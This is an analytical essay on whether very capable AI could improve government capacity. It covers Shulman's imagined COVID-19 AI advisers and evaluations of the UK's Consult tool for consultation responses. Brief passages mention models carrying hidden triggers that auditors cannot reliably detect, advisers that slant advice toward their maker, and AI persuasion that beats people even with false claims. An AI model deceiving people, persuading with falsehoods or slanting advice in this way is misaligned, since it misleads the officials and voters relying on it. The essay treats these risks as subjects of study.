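# Could capable AI make governments better at governing? AI-augmented state capacity and the case for optimism

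## The argument, its terms and what it needs to be true

State capacity is a government's ability to find out what is happening, decide what to do about it, and carry out what it decides. AI-augmented state capacity is the part of that ability that comes from the government's own use of AI. The case for optimism is that officials will be able to use very capable AI themselves, so the governments that have to deal with it may be a good deal better at governing than today's. This is a reply to the many people who expect such AI fairly soon and also expect governments to handle it badly.

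Handling a permit to replace a roof is a small example of state capacity. The town's building office has to find out whether the application is complete and whether the planned roof meets the code, then approve or refuse it. If it approves, it has to send an inspector to check that the builder followed the plan. An office can be good at one of these jobs and bad at another.

Scholars often define state capacity more narrowly. Williams, in *Beyond State Capacity*, uses the term for the bureaucracy's ability to implement the government's policy choices, which would leave out much of the information-gathering and decision-making that people hope AI will improve. On either definition, capacity is uneven. *What is state capacity and why does it matter?*, an Economics Observatory survey for general readers, concludes that no single, unified capacity exists. Peru and Mongolia have similar incomes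 per head, yet in 2020–22 Peru had 45% more deaths than its earlier trend predicted and Mongolia only 1.4% more. Capacity can also shrink in a rich country. Between 2005 and 2024 the United Kingdom lost 0.65 points on the World Bank's index of government effectiveness, which runs from about -2.5 to 2.5, while Afghanistan lost 0.54.

### More to handle and less time

Pessimism about governments starts from their present record. *A state capacity agenda for 2025* (Pahlka and Greenway, 2024) opens with recent American headlines, including one about a "fast-tracked" power project that was approved after 17 years. On this view, powerful AI would add to governments' work and leave them less time to do it.

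*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) illustrates the shortage of time by compressing the technological and political history of 1925–2025 into ten years. The Manhattan Project then starts in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. The speed-up matters because people would not think ten times faster too, so MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a second version in which technology changes at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

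The extra load can come from routine paperwork. *The Government Doesn't Have the Roofing Permit AI* (2026), a blog post, notes that long, complicated forms limit how many people apply for things. Once applicants' AI fills in the forms, that barrier disappears, and an office without AI is flooded with applications. Vaintrob (2025), in *The AI Adoption Gap*, adds that a heavier administrative burden leaves officials with less capacity for the problems AI creates, such as companies taking consequential actions that no regulator understands.

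### The reply as four premises

The optimistic reply needs all of the following to be true.

1. Governing is largely cognitive work.
2. AI makes cognitive work cheap.
3. Governments will use AI for that work in time.
4. They will use it for public ends.

"In time" means before the new demands overwhelm governments. That requires a short enough adoption lag, which is the time between a capability becoming available and a government using it in its work.

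Carl Shulman, who researches the consequences of advanced AI, made the argument in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, where he imagined how the COVID-19 pandemic would have gone with AI advisers at every level of government. Lizka Vaintrob argues that advanced AI could bring an era of competent government, but that the United States will waste the chance unless it invests in adoption. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) expect public managers to gain a much larger supply of "cognitive labour", and they warn that the same technology could make the state too strong or too weak. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, published a piece claiming that AI "might radically improve state capacity", but Bullock wrote it about his own paper, so it adds no independent support. None of these writers takes the last two premises for granted.

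The claim that governing is largely cognitive work is plausible for most desk work. Shulman counts the work of politicians, bureaucrats, scientists and voters as cognitive tasks, and he expects AI to affect such tasks most. Bullock and colleagues describe dividing a policy analyst's job among several AI agents. One reads the licensing rules, another checks case law, and a third contacts outside parties for data. An official then approves or rejects the merged result. Bullock and colleagues leave in-person welfare assessments and delicate diplomacy to people.

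Even if AI does most of the work, the part left to people limits the gain. Suppose that a quarter of the staff time on a roofing permit goes on climbing ladders and attending meetings. If AI did the other three-quarters instantly and for free, the same staff could handle at most four times as many permits. Some delays take no staff time and are even harder to shorten. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the US Food and Drug Administration must announce an advisory committee meeting at least 15 days ahead, and faster analysis doesn't shorten that notice period. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Shulman, raised a different objection, that politics is about power as well as understanding, and a rival party could ask its own AI advisers how to make the government's policy fail.

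The evidence that AI can do cognitive work cheaply is stronger than it was a year ago. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026) tests models on tasks drawn from the work of experienced professionals in 44 occupations, with government among the sectors covered. An average task takes an expert seven hours. The paper found that the scores of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given date) were rising roughly linearly. In autumn 2025, graders rated the best model's work as good as or better than the human expert's 47.6% of the time. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* presents that figure as outright wins, leaving out the ties. On OpenAI's page for *GPT-6 Astra*, released in September 2026, a manager at the legal-software company Harvey credits the newer model with exposing unsupported assumptions in complex legal work,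 but this is a customer's endorsement, not a measurement. Benchmarks also use predefined tasks, while officials spend much of their day working out what the task is.

Even if AI models are capable enough, governments may not use them in time. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that civil servants doing sensitive work in the United States and Britain could not easily use the most powerful models available to the general public. Governments also need to act on what the tools find. Bullock and colleagues cite a field evaluation of a fraud-detection system in which inspectors confirmed that firms flagged as fake did not exist. The tax department was still slow and inconsistent in following up because it had no clear process for acting on the flags.

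Whether a government serves public ends depends on its competence, meaning that it knows what would work and can do it, and on its will to do it. In the comment thread under *The AI Adoption Gap* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Michael Dickens argued that good AI regulation is held back by the government's lack of will, citing SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that he thought was competently written. If he is right, better tools do little and may do harm, because officials who depend on AI products will be reluctant to restrict them. Vaintrob answered that a government needs both, that the United States was not on track for competence, and that nobody should be confident about what will happen to its willingness. Another commenter thought the two were connected, since people oppose AI regulation partly because they expect the government to botch it, and a more competent government might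 therefore find more support for acting.

Dickens's point seems right about the short run, since better drafting doesn't help a bill that the legislature won't pass. But it doesn't apply to the many tasks that governments already want to do and do slowly. For those tasks, the main weakness in the premise about public ends is that a government can be willing and competent and still have the wrong aims.

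Two legal papers are hopeful that courts and citizens could keep a government strengthened by AI in check. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that earlier technologies made government more capable but more opaque, while AI might make it both more capable and easier to scrutinise, though it cautions that politics may prevent this. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) bases its hope on research that may give people more insight into why an AI system acts than they can have into an official's mind. That research is young, and Bullock and colleagues report no consensus yet on how to turn a model's internal workings into reliable explanations. Stronger tools would be just as useful to a government that means harm.

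### A weak form and a strong form

The optimistic reply comes in two strengths, and people often defend the weaker while sounding as if they had shown the stronger. Write F for the event that a government fails at the serious problems it faces over some period, and A for the arrival of very capable AI. A pessimist who pictures AI arriving in front of today's offices is estimating

P(F | A, with capacity as it is today).

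The weak form is that this estimate is too high, because capable AI raises state capacity:

P(F | A) < P(F | A, with capacity as it is today).

The strong form compares a world that has very capable AI with a world that lacks it:

P(F | A) < P(F | not A).

This amounts to a negative correlation between very capable AI and government failure. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government would fail with probability 0.3 in a world without such AI, 0.8 if the AI came and government offices stayed as they are, and 0.5 if the AI came and those offices made some use of it. The weak form is then true, because using AI makes the government less likely to fail once the AI exists. The strong form is false, because the government is still more likely to fail than if nobody had built the AI.

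The weak form could be false, although a modest gain in capacity is enough to make it true. Vaintrob warns that careless adoption could let outsiders shape what government systems do, or lead agencies to automate work that AI cannot yet do reliably. A government that adopted AI that badly might end up with less capacity than before.

The strong form is harder to satisfy, and its wording can mislead. A government cannot mishandle a technology that doesn't exist, so F has to cover all the serious problems each world would bring, including pandemics and wars. If only well-run countries managed to build very capable AI, AI and good government would be correlated even if AI did nothing to improve government, and a badly run country would gain nothing by acquiring it. The four premises are about cause, which is what an official deciding whether to adopt the tools needs to know.

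### A break-even example

Every number in this example is invented. Set today's demands on a government at 1 and today's capacity at 1. Very capable AI multiplies the demands by 4. An office that fully adopts AI can handle 6 times as much as before, and an office that doesn't adopt it handles the same as before. Let a be the share of the government's offices, all of equal size, that have adopted. Total capacity is then

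6a + (1 − a) = 1 + 5a.

The government keeps up when 1 + 5a is at least 4, which means that a is at least 0.6.

| Share adopted (a) | Capacity (1 + 5a) | Demands | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 4 | Fails, handling half the load |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | Breaks even |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | Succeeds, with capacity to spare |

The AI is identical in all three rows, so the outcome depends on adoption. At a = 0.2, capacity has doubled and the weak form holds, but the government is further behind than it was before AI arrived. The strong form holds only if a is above 0.6.

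Better tools help less than one might expect. If AI multiplies demands by m and a fully adopting office's capacity by k, the break-even share of adoption is (m − 1)/(k − 1). With m at 4, raising k from 6 to 11 lowers that share from 0.6 to 0.3, and a government stuck at 0.2 would need k to reach 16. If demands grew eightfold while k stayed at 6, the formula gives 1.4, so even full adoption would not be enough. The example therefore optimistically assumes that AI raises the ceiling on capacity by more than it raises demand. A sixfold gain also requires AI to take over at least five-sixths of an office's staff time.

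The model can also include timing. Demands on government rise because the rest of society adopts AI, so let b be the share of society outside government that has done so, and let demands be 1 + 3b. The government keeps up as long as a, the share of its own offices that have adopted AI, is at least 0.6b. It can trail the rest of society a little, but it needs to start early. When half of society has adopted AI, 30% of government offices must have done so too. Vaintrob adds that trailing may do more harm over time, because if AI improves at an accelerating rate, a government that stays a fixed number of months behind falls further behind in capability.

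The break-even share is too optimistic because it averages over offices that cannot transfer their gains to each other. A visa office with time to spare cannot shorten the queue at the building office. At a = 0.6, four offices in ten still face four times the demands with the capacity they had before, and these may include the offices that matter most in a crisis.

For real systems, facts must replace the invented numbers, and the same questions apply to each case. Did the tool work? Did the government adopt it, and how long after it first could have? Did anyone act on the results? Who benefited, the public or the people who controlled the tool?

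## AI advisers in a replay of the COVID-19 pandemic

Shulman's pandemic example covers the use of AI advisers from the years before 2020 to the arguments over vaccination. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he assumed that the advisers would be honest and good at forecasting, and that the people using them would know it. The question here is whether governments would have acted differently with such advisers, which is separate from how accurate AI forecasts really are.

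An adviser could change a leader's decision by supplying knowledge, a forecast of the leader's own political interest, or cover against blame. Take a leader deciding whether to pay for a vaccine that may not work. Let p be the leader's estimate of the chance that it works, V the political reward if it does, and L the blame if it doesn't. A leader who cares only about their career pays for the vaccine if

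pV > (1 − p)L.

Knowledge corrects the leader's estimate of p, the chance that a policy works, and a political forecast corrects the estimate of V, the political gain if it does. Cover lowers L, the political loss if the policy fails, because a leader who followed advice that everyone respects is harder to blame. With the invented values p = 0.5, V = 4 and L = 6, the leader refuses, since the expected gain, pV, is 2 and the expected loss, (1 − p)L, is 3. If cover halves L, the expected loss falls to 1.5 and the leader agrees. Better information can also make the leader less willing to act, by showing that p or V is lower than they thought.

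### Before the outbreak and in its first weeks

Shulman estimates that COVID-19 caused more than $10 trillion in damage and thinks that spending up to $100 billion a year to prevent pandemics would have been worth it. That much spending is justified if a pandemic on this scale has a 1% chance of occurring each year and the money reliably prevents it. But he also says that people in public health already knew that such pandemics recur and, after the SARS and MERS outbreaks, that coronaviruses were a leading candidate to cause one. An adviser who forecasts a leader's own political interests could even discourage the spending. At 1% a year, the chance of a pandemic during a four-year term is about 4%, so an honest adviser would have to tell a selfish president that the money would probably win no votes.

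Shulman suggests that local officials in Wuhan may have held back early reports to protect their careers. In his scenario, senior officials have an AI adviser that pieces together newspaper articles and conflicting reports, and warns them how badly an uncontrolled outbreak would damage the party. Local officials have one that recommends reporting the cases, and they can point to that advice if a superior is angry. Once the outbreak is known, the advisers help to stop flights and judge whether contact tracing is keeping up.

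A superior who punishes bad news can still punish an official who had excellent advice from an AI to report it, so leaders would have to promise protection beforehand and keep that promise. The case for AI advice to senior officials is stronger, because they had an interest in knowing the facts but lacked them.

### The failed American test

Shulman says the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) botched its own test while preventing anyone else from testing, and that a good adviser would have told the president to overrule it. He is roughly right about the botched test, but official inquiries describe the CDC as less obstructive than he suggests. *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022), a review by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, shows that the power to authorise tests lay with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA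 expected the CDC's test to meet the country's early needs, as was usual, and authorised no other until 29 February 2020.

| Date in 2020 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 15 January | The CDC's lead scientist on the test asks for about 20 more staff and eventually gets about 13, some of them part-time |
| 4 February | The FDA authorises the CDC's test, a day after receiving the complete application |
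| 10–12 February | The CDC tells the FDA that 10 public health laboratories, then 26, have problems with the test |
| 21 February | The FDA learns that only seven public health laboratories are using it |
| 29 February | The FDA lets qualified laboratories start using their own tests before it reviews them |

The test came from a research laboratory that normally had two or three scientists and a budget of at most $300,000 a year. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023) found that this laboratory had no written procedures for making test kits, and that the CDC's emergency plans didn't cover the job either. Some other parts of the CDC held back help to keep their own teams together. Outside manufacturers needed at least two weeks to supply the viral material for checking the kits, so a second CDC laboratory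 made it while also making the kits' ingredients, two jobs it normally kept apart to avoid contamination. An FDA official later blamed contamination for the kits' failure, though the CDC's own analysis couldn't determine the cause.

The CDC then shipped the kits before finishing its quality checks. According to KQED's *CDC Report*, an internal review obtained by NPR found that laboratory officials knew the kit had a high failure rate and released it anyway. An AI warning that the test was unreliable would not have given those officials new information.

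An AI adviser might have helped senior CDC officials and the FDA. The FDA was in regular contact with the CDC but not with the laboratories using the test, and it learned from news reports that fewer of them were testing than it had assumed. An adviser with access to both agencies' records could have counted the working laboratories on 12 February, nine days before the FDA found out. It would also have had to doubt the CDC's assurance, given on 21 February, that testing was meeting the nation's needs. Many laboratories didn't know they could apply for authorisation themselves, which either an AI or a mass email could have told them.

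Changing the rule had a quick effect. Seven laboratories said within a week that they would start testing, and 65 had said so by late March. GAO, Congress's auditor, counts two authorised tests and collection devices by the end of February and 23 by the end of March. But the FDA's looser policies also let some faulty tests onto the market. Opening up a few weeks earlier would probably have been right despite that risk. Advice also couldn't have produced virus samples. Of the 226 test developers who had looked for validation material, 173 told the inspector general that these samples were hard to get.

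Some of this had been known for longer. The watchdog group POGO reported that a CDC whistleblower had warned against centralising early testing at the agency, and found no sign that a federal task force on emergency testing had heeded him. BuzzFeed News blamed the failure on decades of neglect of the CDC's laboratories by Congress, presidents and the agency's own leaders. The HHS Office of Inspector General noted in another report that no single federal body oversees everyone involved in emergency testing. So an AI adviser could have exposed the failure sooner, perhaps by more than a week, but somebody would still have had to find the staff in January.

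### Paying for vaccines and testing them

Operation Warp Speed was the US programme that paid to mass-produce vaccines before trials had shown whether they worked. Shulman thinks the government should have spent at least ten times as much on it. He thinks it was cautious mostly because politicians look foolish if they buy a vaccine that fails, but are rarely blamed for the extra deaths if they buy too little. He imagines a public AI adviser, "HonestGPT", whose estimates everyone can see. Following its advice would protect politicians if the vaccine failed, and ignoring it would make them look bad if the delay led to deaths.

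Shulman gives no calculation for the tenfold figure, but a rough one is easy. If the pandemic does $10 trillion of damage over two years, the world loses about $417 billion a month, and a country that bears a quarter of this loses about $104 billion a month. Raising that country's vaccine budget from $10 billion to $100 billion would pay for itself if it ended the losses 26 days sooner, or halved them 52 days sooner. Anyone in a finance ministry could have done this sum in 2020. It is harder to know how much sooner the money would bring vaccines, since factories take time to build and trials take time to run. Shulman thinks the people who best understood vaccines were more likely to expect them quickly, and that politicians couldn't tell those people from the rest. If he is right, an adviser who could identify the right experts would have been very valuable.

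European governments bargained over vaccine prices, and Shulman says they lost $10 or $100 for every dollar they saved, though he doesn't show how he gets that ratio. Even if it holds for a single country, paying more may only move that country up the queue for doses. If every government's AI adviser recommended outbidding the others, prices would rise, and the world would gain only to the extent that the extra money expanded production.

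Challenge trials are the most ambitious part of the scenario. In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers vaccinate thousands of people and wait for enough participants to catch the disease. In a challenge trial, they infect volunteers on purpose, which takes far fewer people and far less time. President Trump wanted a vaccine before the 2020 election, so Shulman's imagined AI adviser would have told him that challenge trials could bring one months earlier and help his chances of reelection. It would also have listed what would stall the plan, such as arguments over producing a suitable version of the virus and committees that went home for the weekend without deciding.

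The actual dates are discouraging. Britain authorised its first COVID-19 vaccine in December 2020, based on an ordinary trial. The first COVID-19 challenge trial, in London, began infecting volunteers only in March 2021, and it aimed to find a safe infectious dose, not to test a vaccine. Better advice might have shortened the part of the delay caused by hesitation. The rest came from laboratory work and the ethical worry that doctors had no reliable treatment for a volunteer who became seriously ill. Trials in young, healthy volunteers also can't show whether a vaccine protects older people. Shulman's proposal needed somebody to start making the virus in early 2020, and a faster result would have mattered only if manufacturers had made doses in advance.

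### Can the adviser know, and will people believe it?

Wiblin pressed Shulman on whether intelligence alone can answer social questions, some of which may need experiments. Shulman replied that some people already forecast such things better than others, so skill matters, and that AI would apply vastly more effort. Elsewhere in the conversation he partly conceded the point, saying that a model can't learn to predict recessions the way it learns Go, by playing millions of games, because the world has only one economic history. Models would face the same problem in forecasting a new pandemic.

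Wiblin also doubted that people would trust the adviser, however good its record. Shulman answered that the people already in power matter most, and they could use AI that their own allies had built or audited. Voters could follow later, and he thinks that if honest advice led even 5% of them to switch sides, they would be an enormous political force. Shulman's answer is more plausible for a president than for the public. He notes that audiences prefer news that confirms what they believe, and he expects some people to want AI that protects their convictions. His best guess is still that AI will improve public understanding on balance.

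Wiblin objected that rivals would have advisers of their own. In 2020, for example, the Democrats might have asked theirs how to slow the vaccine down. Shulman said that many activists and voters would find this appalling, and that sabotage benefits a party only when the public blames the wrong people, which AI could help voters avoid. This reply works only if voters trust an honest adviser, so the previous difficulty applies here too.

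Shulman also questioned why an official should trust ChatGPT's advice on regulating OpenAI if it recommends rules that suit OpenAI. He said rival parties must be able to test such advice. Computer scientists on the left and the right would each train a model, or take an existing one, and tune it to predict events accurately. They would then examine its internal workings to find what it represents as true. If the two sides' models agreed, a politician or journalist could cite the answer the way people cite geology, on which scientists of every religion agree.

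That would be a strong safeguard, but governments probably won't have it when they first need it. Shulman says that auditors cannot yet be sure of finding a hidden trigger that makes a model change its behaviour, and that the country or company with the best model may refuse to hand it over. As a partial remedy, he suggests that a party could cross-examine a stronger model it doesn't trust by using a weaker one it does. In a pandemic, the parties would have to do all this before the first cases.

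### What AI arguments do to people's minds

The best recent evidence on AI's power to change minds concerns persuasion, which is easier to measure than trust. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

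| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had prepared for about eight hours on issues they chose, with cash prizes for the best. Coaching against the AI that had beaten them didn't close the gap, but slowing the AI to human speed and cutting its messages to human length brought it level with the coached debaters. In the fourth experiment, which measured behaviour, participants received a £1 bonus and could give some of it to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave about 15 pence more on average than those who had talked to a professional canvasser.

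The result both supports and weakens Shulman's case. AI can change people's opinions, and 48% of participants who began against a position supported it after talking to an AI. But the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were largely unable to tell which claims were false. An AI campaigning against vaccines would have the same advantages as one campaigning for them. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that companies could tilt public debate by choosing which positions their models will argue for. This is a larger-scale version of Shulman's worry about a self-serving adviser.

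When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero, and neither group's effect on donations was still detectable. This fading matters less for vaccination than for an election, because people can get a dose the day they change their mind, but it would matter for boosters.

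Shulman's remedy for vaccine refusal relies on the source as well as the argument. He pictures Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company, telling conservatives that refusing vaccines was killing conservative voters in particular. The experiments can't confirm that this would work, because the researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The participants were also paid online volunteers whose careers didn't depend on their answers, so the results don't show whether a minister would overrule an agency on an AI's advice.

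### Competence and will

Even if every adviser in this scenario worked as Shulman hopes, the most serious objection would still stand, which is Dickens's point that governments lack will more than competence. Officials who expect to lose from the right decision won't make it just because they are better informed, and they may even use what they learn to find a respectable reason for doing nothing.

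Shulman's example is a good answer to part of this. Some of what looks like a lack of will is a leader's mistake about their own interest or a reasonable fear of blame. Advice can correct the mistake, which changes V in the earlier formula, and reduce the fear, which lowers L. But when V really is small, advice won't help. With p = 0.7, V = 1 and L halved to 3, the leader compares an expected gain of 0.7 with an expected loss of 0.9 and still refuses.

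The argument for AI advisers is therefore strongest where someone with the power to act was missing a fact. The FDA's ignorance about the laboratories is the clearest case, and early warning from Wuhan to Beijing is a plausible one. The argument holds in part for Warp Speed, whose backers wanted a vaccine but needed political cover and a good estimate of what money could buy. The case for challenge trials holds as a reason to start preparing early, though the months Shulman hopes to save are uncertain. The argument is weak for spending before a pandemic, because the facts were public and the political reward was small. It is least certain for vaccine refusal, since success depends on millions of people trusting the same honest source while others argue the opposite with equally persuasive tools.

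Dickens's second point, that officials who depend on AI will be reluctant to restrict it, makes AI regulation harder than the pandemic. He compared AI with Microsoft Office, which is so embedded in government that its maker can get away with bad practices. Vaintrob replied that AI companies would have even more influence over a government that had no expertise of its own or relied on a single supplier. Hiring experts and buying from several companies would indeed weaken any one supplier's hold. It wouldn't remove the officials' interest in keeping the tools as a whole. If D is what they lose by restricting a product that their offices run on, they act only when

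pV > (1 − p)L + D.

D was close to zero in the pandemic because buying vaccines didn't threaten anyone's software. For rules on AI, D grows with every office that adopts AI tools.

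## Reading public consultations and legal codes with language models

Governments often consult the public before changing a rule, and someone has to read the replies. British government departments run about 600 of these consultations a year, and a few attract more than 100,000 responses. Officials usually read a sample, list the common themes, and then mark which of them each response raises. *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, from the Incubator for AI, reports that many departments pay consultants to do this, which can take months and cost up to £100,000 each time. The Incubator is a team of engineers inside the UK government, and its tool Consult does much of this reading with a language model. Consult has a record that can be checked, unlike the pandemic advisers Shulman imagines.

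### How Consult works

In May 2025 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published a technical description of Consult, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Its process has six steps.

1. The model adds background to each consultation question, so that the question makes sense on its own.
2. It labels each response as for or against the proposal, sorts the responses into batches by that label, and lists the themes in each batch.
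3. It merges similar themes and rewords them so that they don't take sides. For a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, a theme might be "freedom of choice" or "making healthy food cheaper".
4. Officials edit the list, for example by splitting a theme or adding one.
5. The model goes through the responses again, assigns each one any themes that fit, and gives a reason.
6. Officials check the assignments, and a dashboard shows how often each theme came up.

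The list of themes comes from all the responses, whereas officials working by hand usually build theirs from a sample.

To measure how well the fifth step works, the Incubator compares the tool's themes with a human reviewer's and calculates an F1 score. This combines precision, the share of the tool's themes that the reviewer also chose, with recall, the share of the reviewer's themes that the tool found. F1 is their harmonic mean:

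F1 = 2 / (1/precision + 1/recall).

Suppose the tool gives a response themes A and B, and the reviewer gives it A, B and C. Both of the tool's themes are right, so precision is 1. It found two of the reviewer's three, so recall is 2/3. F1 is then 2/(1 + 1.5), or 0.8. The evaluators average the F1 scores of all responses, so an average of 0.8 doesn't mean that the tool got 80% of responses completely right.

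### The Scottish trial

Consult's first live test was a Scottish Government consultation on regulating cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. It drew about 2,000 responses to six open questions. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports that four officials edited the themes and six then checked every theme the tool assigned to a response. The average F1 score was 0.76. The officials left the tool's themes unchanged for 60% of responses, and the median check took 23 seconds.

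Makinson and colleagues argue that the remaining differences hardly mattered, because policymakers care about which themes are most common and the two rankings were close, with themes moving by about one place on average. But the example they give is less reassuring than they suggest. On the second question, the tool counted 318 responses for theme A and 277 for theme B, while the reviewers counted 250 for A and 329 for B, so a minister who saw only the tool's ranking would have been wrong about the public's leading concern.

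The tool also often missed reasons that the list of themes left out. It used the label "Other", meant for reasons that no theme covered, 47 times, while the officials who reviewed its work used it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where officials added "Other", they also removed the label "No reason given", so the tool had recorded about 240 answers as giving no reason when an official found one. The tool had condensed a longer list of themes into the one that officials edited, and they later decided that the longer list had covered most of the answers they marked "Other". Some of the 793 were not mistakes by the tool, because officials also used "Other" for general hostility or when they had forgotten a theme.

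Editing the themes was the hardest part. It took several rounds of discussion with an engineer, which didn't get any easier, and Makinson and colleagues concluded that the process wouldn't scale. Still, the officials thought Consult had saved them a lot of time overall.

### Fifty thousand responses about water

The Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the regulation of water companies in England and Wales, used Consult in 2025. According to the UK government press release *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, the tool sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. Its F1 score was 0.79 against one group of reviewers and 0.82 against another, while the two groups scored 0.74 against each other.

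Twenty-two hours is too little time to check 50,000 responses, as it allows only 1.6 seconds for each. At the Scottish pace of 23 seconds, it covers about 3,400 checks. The Commission compared the tool with human reviewers on a sample. That is sensible, but it means nobody checked most of the assignments individually.

The responses were also less varied than you might expect from the total. The Independent Water Commission (2025) reports that 48,345 of the 50,114 responses came through four campaigns run by groups such as 38 Degrees and Surfers Against Sewage, and only 1,605 came through the official online form. Two of the campaigns, with 4,146 responses between them, didn't follow the questionnaire, so the Commission considered them separately. Its policy experts read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and charities one by one. The language model therefore mostly processed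 short answers from the public, while people read the documents most likely to contain detailed evidence.

### Do the scores mean what they seem to mean?

The reviewers in these tests saw the tool's themes already ticked on the screen and changed the ones they disagreed with. People who edit a suggested answer tend to stay close to it, an effect called anchoring, and this can make the tool look more accurate than it is. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reviewer working alone would choose exactly the tool's themes for half the responses, but accepts the tool's themes for one response in five without really considering them. The reviewer will then leave 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%, of the tool's answers unchanged, which is the Scottish figure.

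The Scottish officials actively reviewed the tool's work. They added themes 1,671 times and removed them 763 times, and they took longer over longer answers. Even so, the tool did worse in an earlier test in which people chose the themes themselves. DSIT had two policy advisers label 200 responses to each of three questions, and used a senior adviser's answers as the standard. The tool matched the senior adviser on themes 62% of the time, compared with 70% to 73% for the two advisers. The two advisers matched each other only 62% of the time, so no score on this task can come near 100%.

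The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), a larger study, contains a more troubling result. In it, 125 people reviewed 87,738 answers to a Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) consultation on disability benefits, with two reviewers per answer in the first phase and one in the second. The main finding was that the tool matched a reviewer more closely (0.816) than two reviewers matched each other (0.710). But the 0.816 comes from the second phase and the 0.710 from the first.

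A separate set of campaign responses shows why that matters. When two people reviewed each answer, the tool scored 0.46 and 0.42 against them, slightly below their score of 0.48 against each other. When one person reviewed each answer, it scored 0.86.

| Test | Tool against reviewers (F1) | Reviewers against each other (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Scottish Government | 0.76 | Not measured |
| Water Commission | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
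| DWP, main responses | 0.816 (second phase) | 0.710 (first phase) |
| DWP, campaign responses, first phase | 0.46 and 0.42 | 0.48 |
| DWP, campaign responses, second phase | 0.86 | Not measured |

The evaluation doesn't explain the jump. Clearer themes may account for some of it, since policy experts gave more feedback on them between the phases of the main exercise. Reviewers may also have become more willing to accept what was on the screen. Whatever the cause, a score that can nearly double between phases can't be compared with a human score from the other phase. The Water Commission's figures are better evidence because both comparisons come from the same exercise.

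The government's press release on that exercise makes a misleading comparison, though. It compares how often the tool agreed with one or both groups of reviewers (83%) with how often the two groups agreed with each other (55%). This favours the tool, because it could match either group, while each group could match only the other. The Incubator for AI's *Insights* page reports that reviewers made no changes to the tool's themes for 64% to 69% of responses. If those are the figures for the two groups, the tool matched both groups on about 64 + 69 − 83 = 50% of responses.

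Each human group can be given the same two chances to match. The first group matched the tool or the second group on about 64 + 55 − 50 = 69% of responses, and the second group matched the tool or the first on about 69 + 55 − 50 = 74%. The tool's 83% is still the highest, but its lead is 9 to 14 points instead of 28. Anchoring may explain part of the remaining lead, since both groups started from the tool's answers.

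Consult's developers also ran these evaluations. To their credit, they published unflattering numbers and released the code, which lets outsiders repeat the tests on other data. An evaluation by a separate team, with reviewers who couldn't see the tool's answers, would be more informative than another large test of the same design.

Such a test should also check whose views the tool misreads. The DWP evaluation found that accuracy was almost the same for people who did and didn't report a disability. But the Department for Transport's tool, built with Google Cloud and the Alan Turing Institute, was systematically less accurate for some demographic groups, according to Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias*. That tool assigns a theme only when most of several models agree. The department relies on officials to review the themes, which helps to ensure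 the list is complete but doesn't correct responses that the models have put under the wrong theme.

### How much time does it save?

The UK government often repeats that its Consult tool could save officials 75,000 days of work a year. The government's *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* bases the claim on about 500 consultations a year, which cost £20 million in staff time to analyse, an average of 150 days and £40,000 each. But 75,000 days is the government's estimate of all the time officials now spend on this analysis, so the tool would save that much only if it were used on every consultation and left officials no analysis to do.

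Officials still have plenty to do. When DSIT used the software on 800 responses about digital inclusion, it found the main themes faster, but the Incubator for AI reports that writing the full report still required reading every response. The same team's tool for planning records, Extract, also saves less time overall than its speed suggests. The UK government's roadmap for digital services says Extract can finish in under a minute a task that takes one to two hours by hand. But the evaluation of Extract found that people had to check and correct the results, and estimated that the tool cut the total time spent creating records by about half.

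Sorting consultation responses is a small part of policymaking, as the Water Commission's timeline shows. The Commission published an interim summary 41 days after its call for evidence closed on 23 April 2025, and a final summary after 89 days. Both used themes that Consult could produce in an afternoon. According to the UK government's *Independent Commission for Water* page, the UK and Welsh governments then had to respond, consult again on their proposals and possibly legislate. The government claims that Consult sped up its decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator, but doesn't estimate by how much. A few weeks is plausible, because reading tens of thousands of short answers by hand would have taken the Commission's staff a long time. Choosing what to recommend, negotiating it between two governments and passing a law take as long as before.

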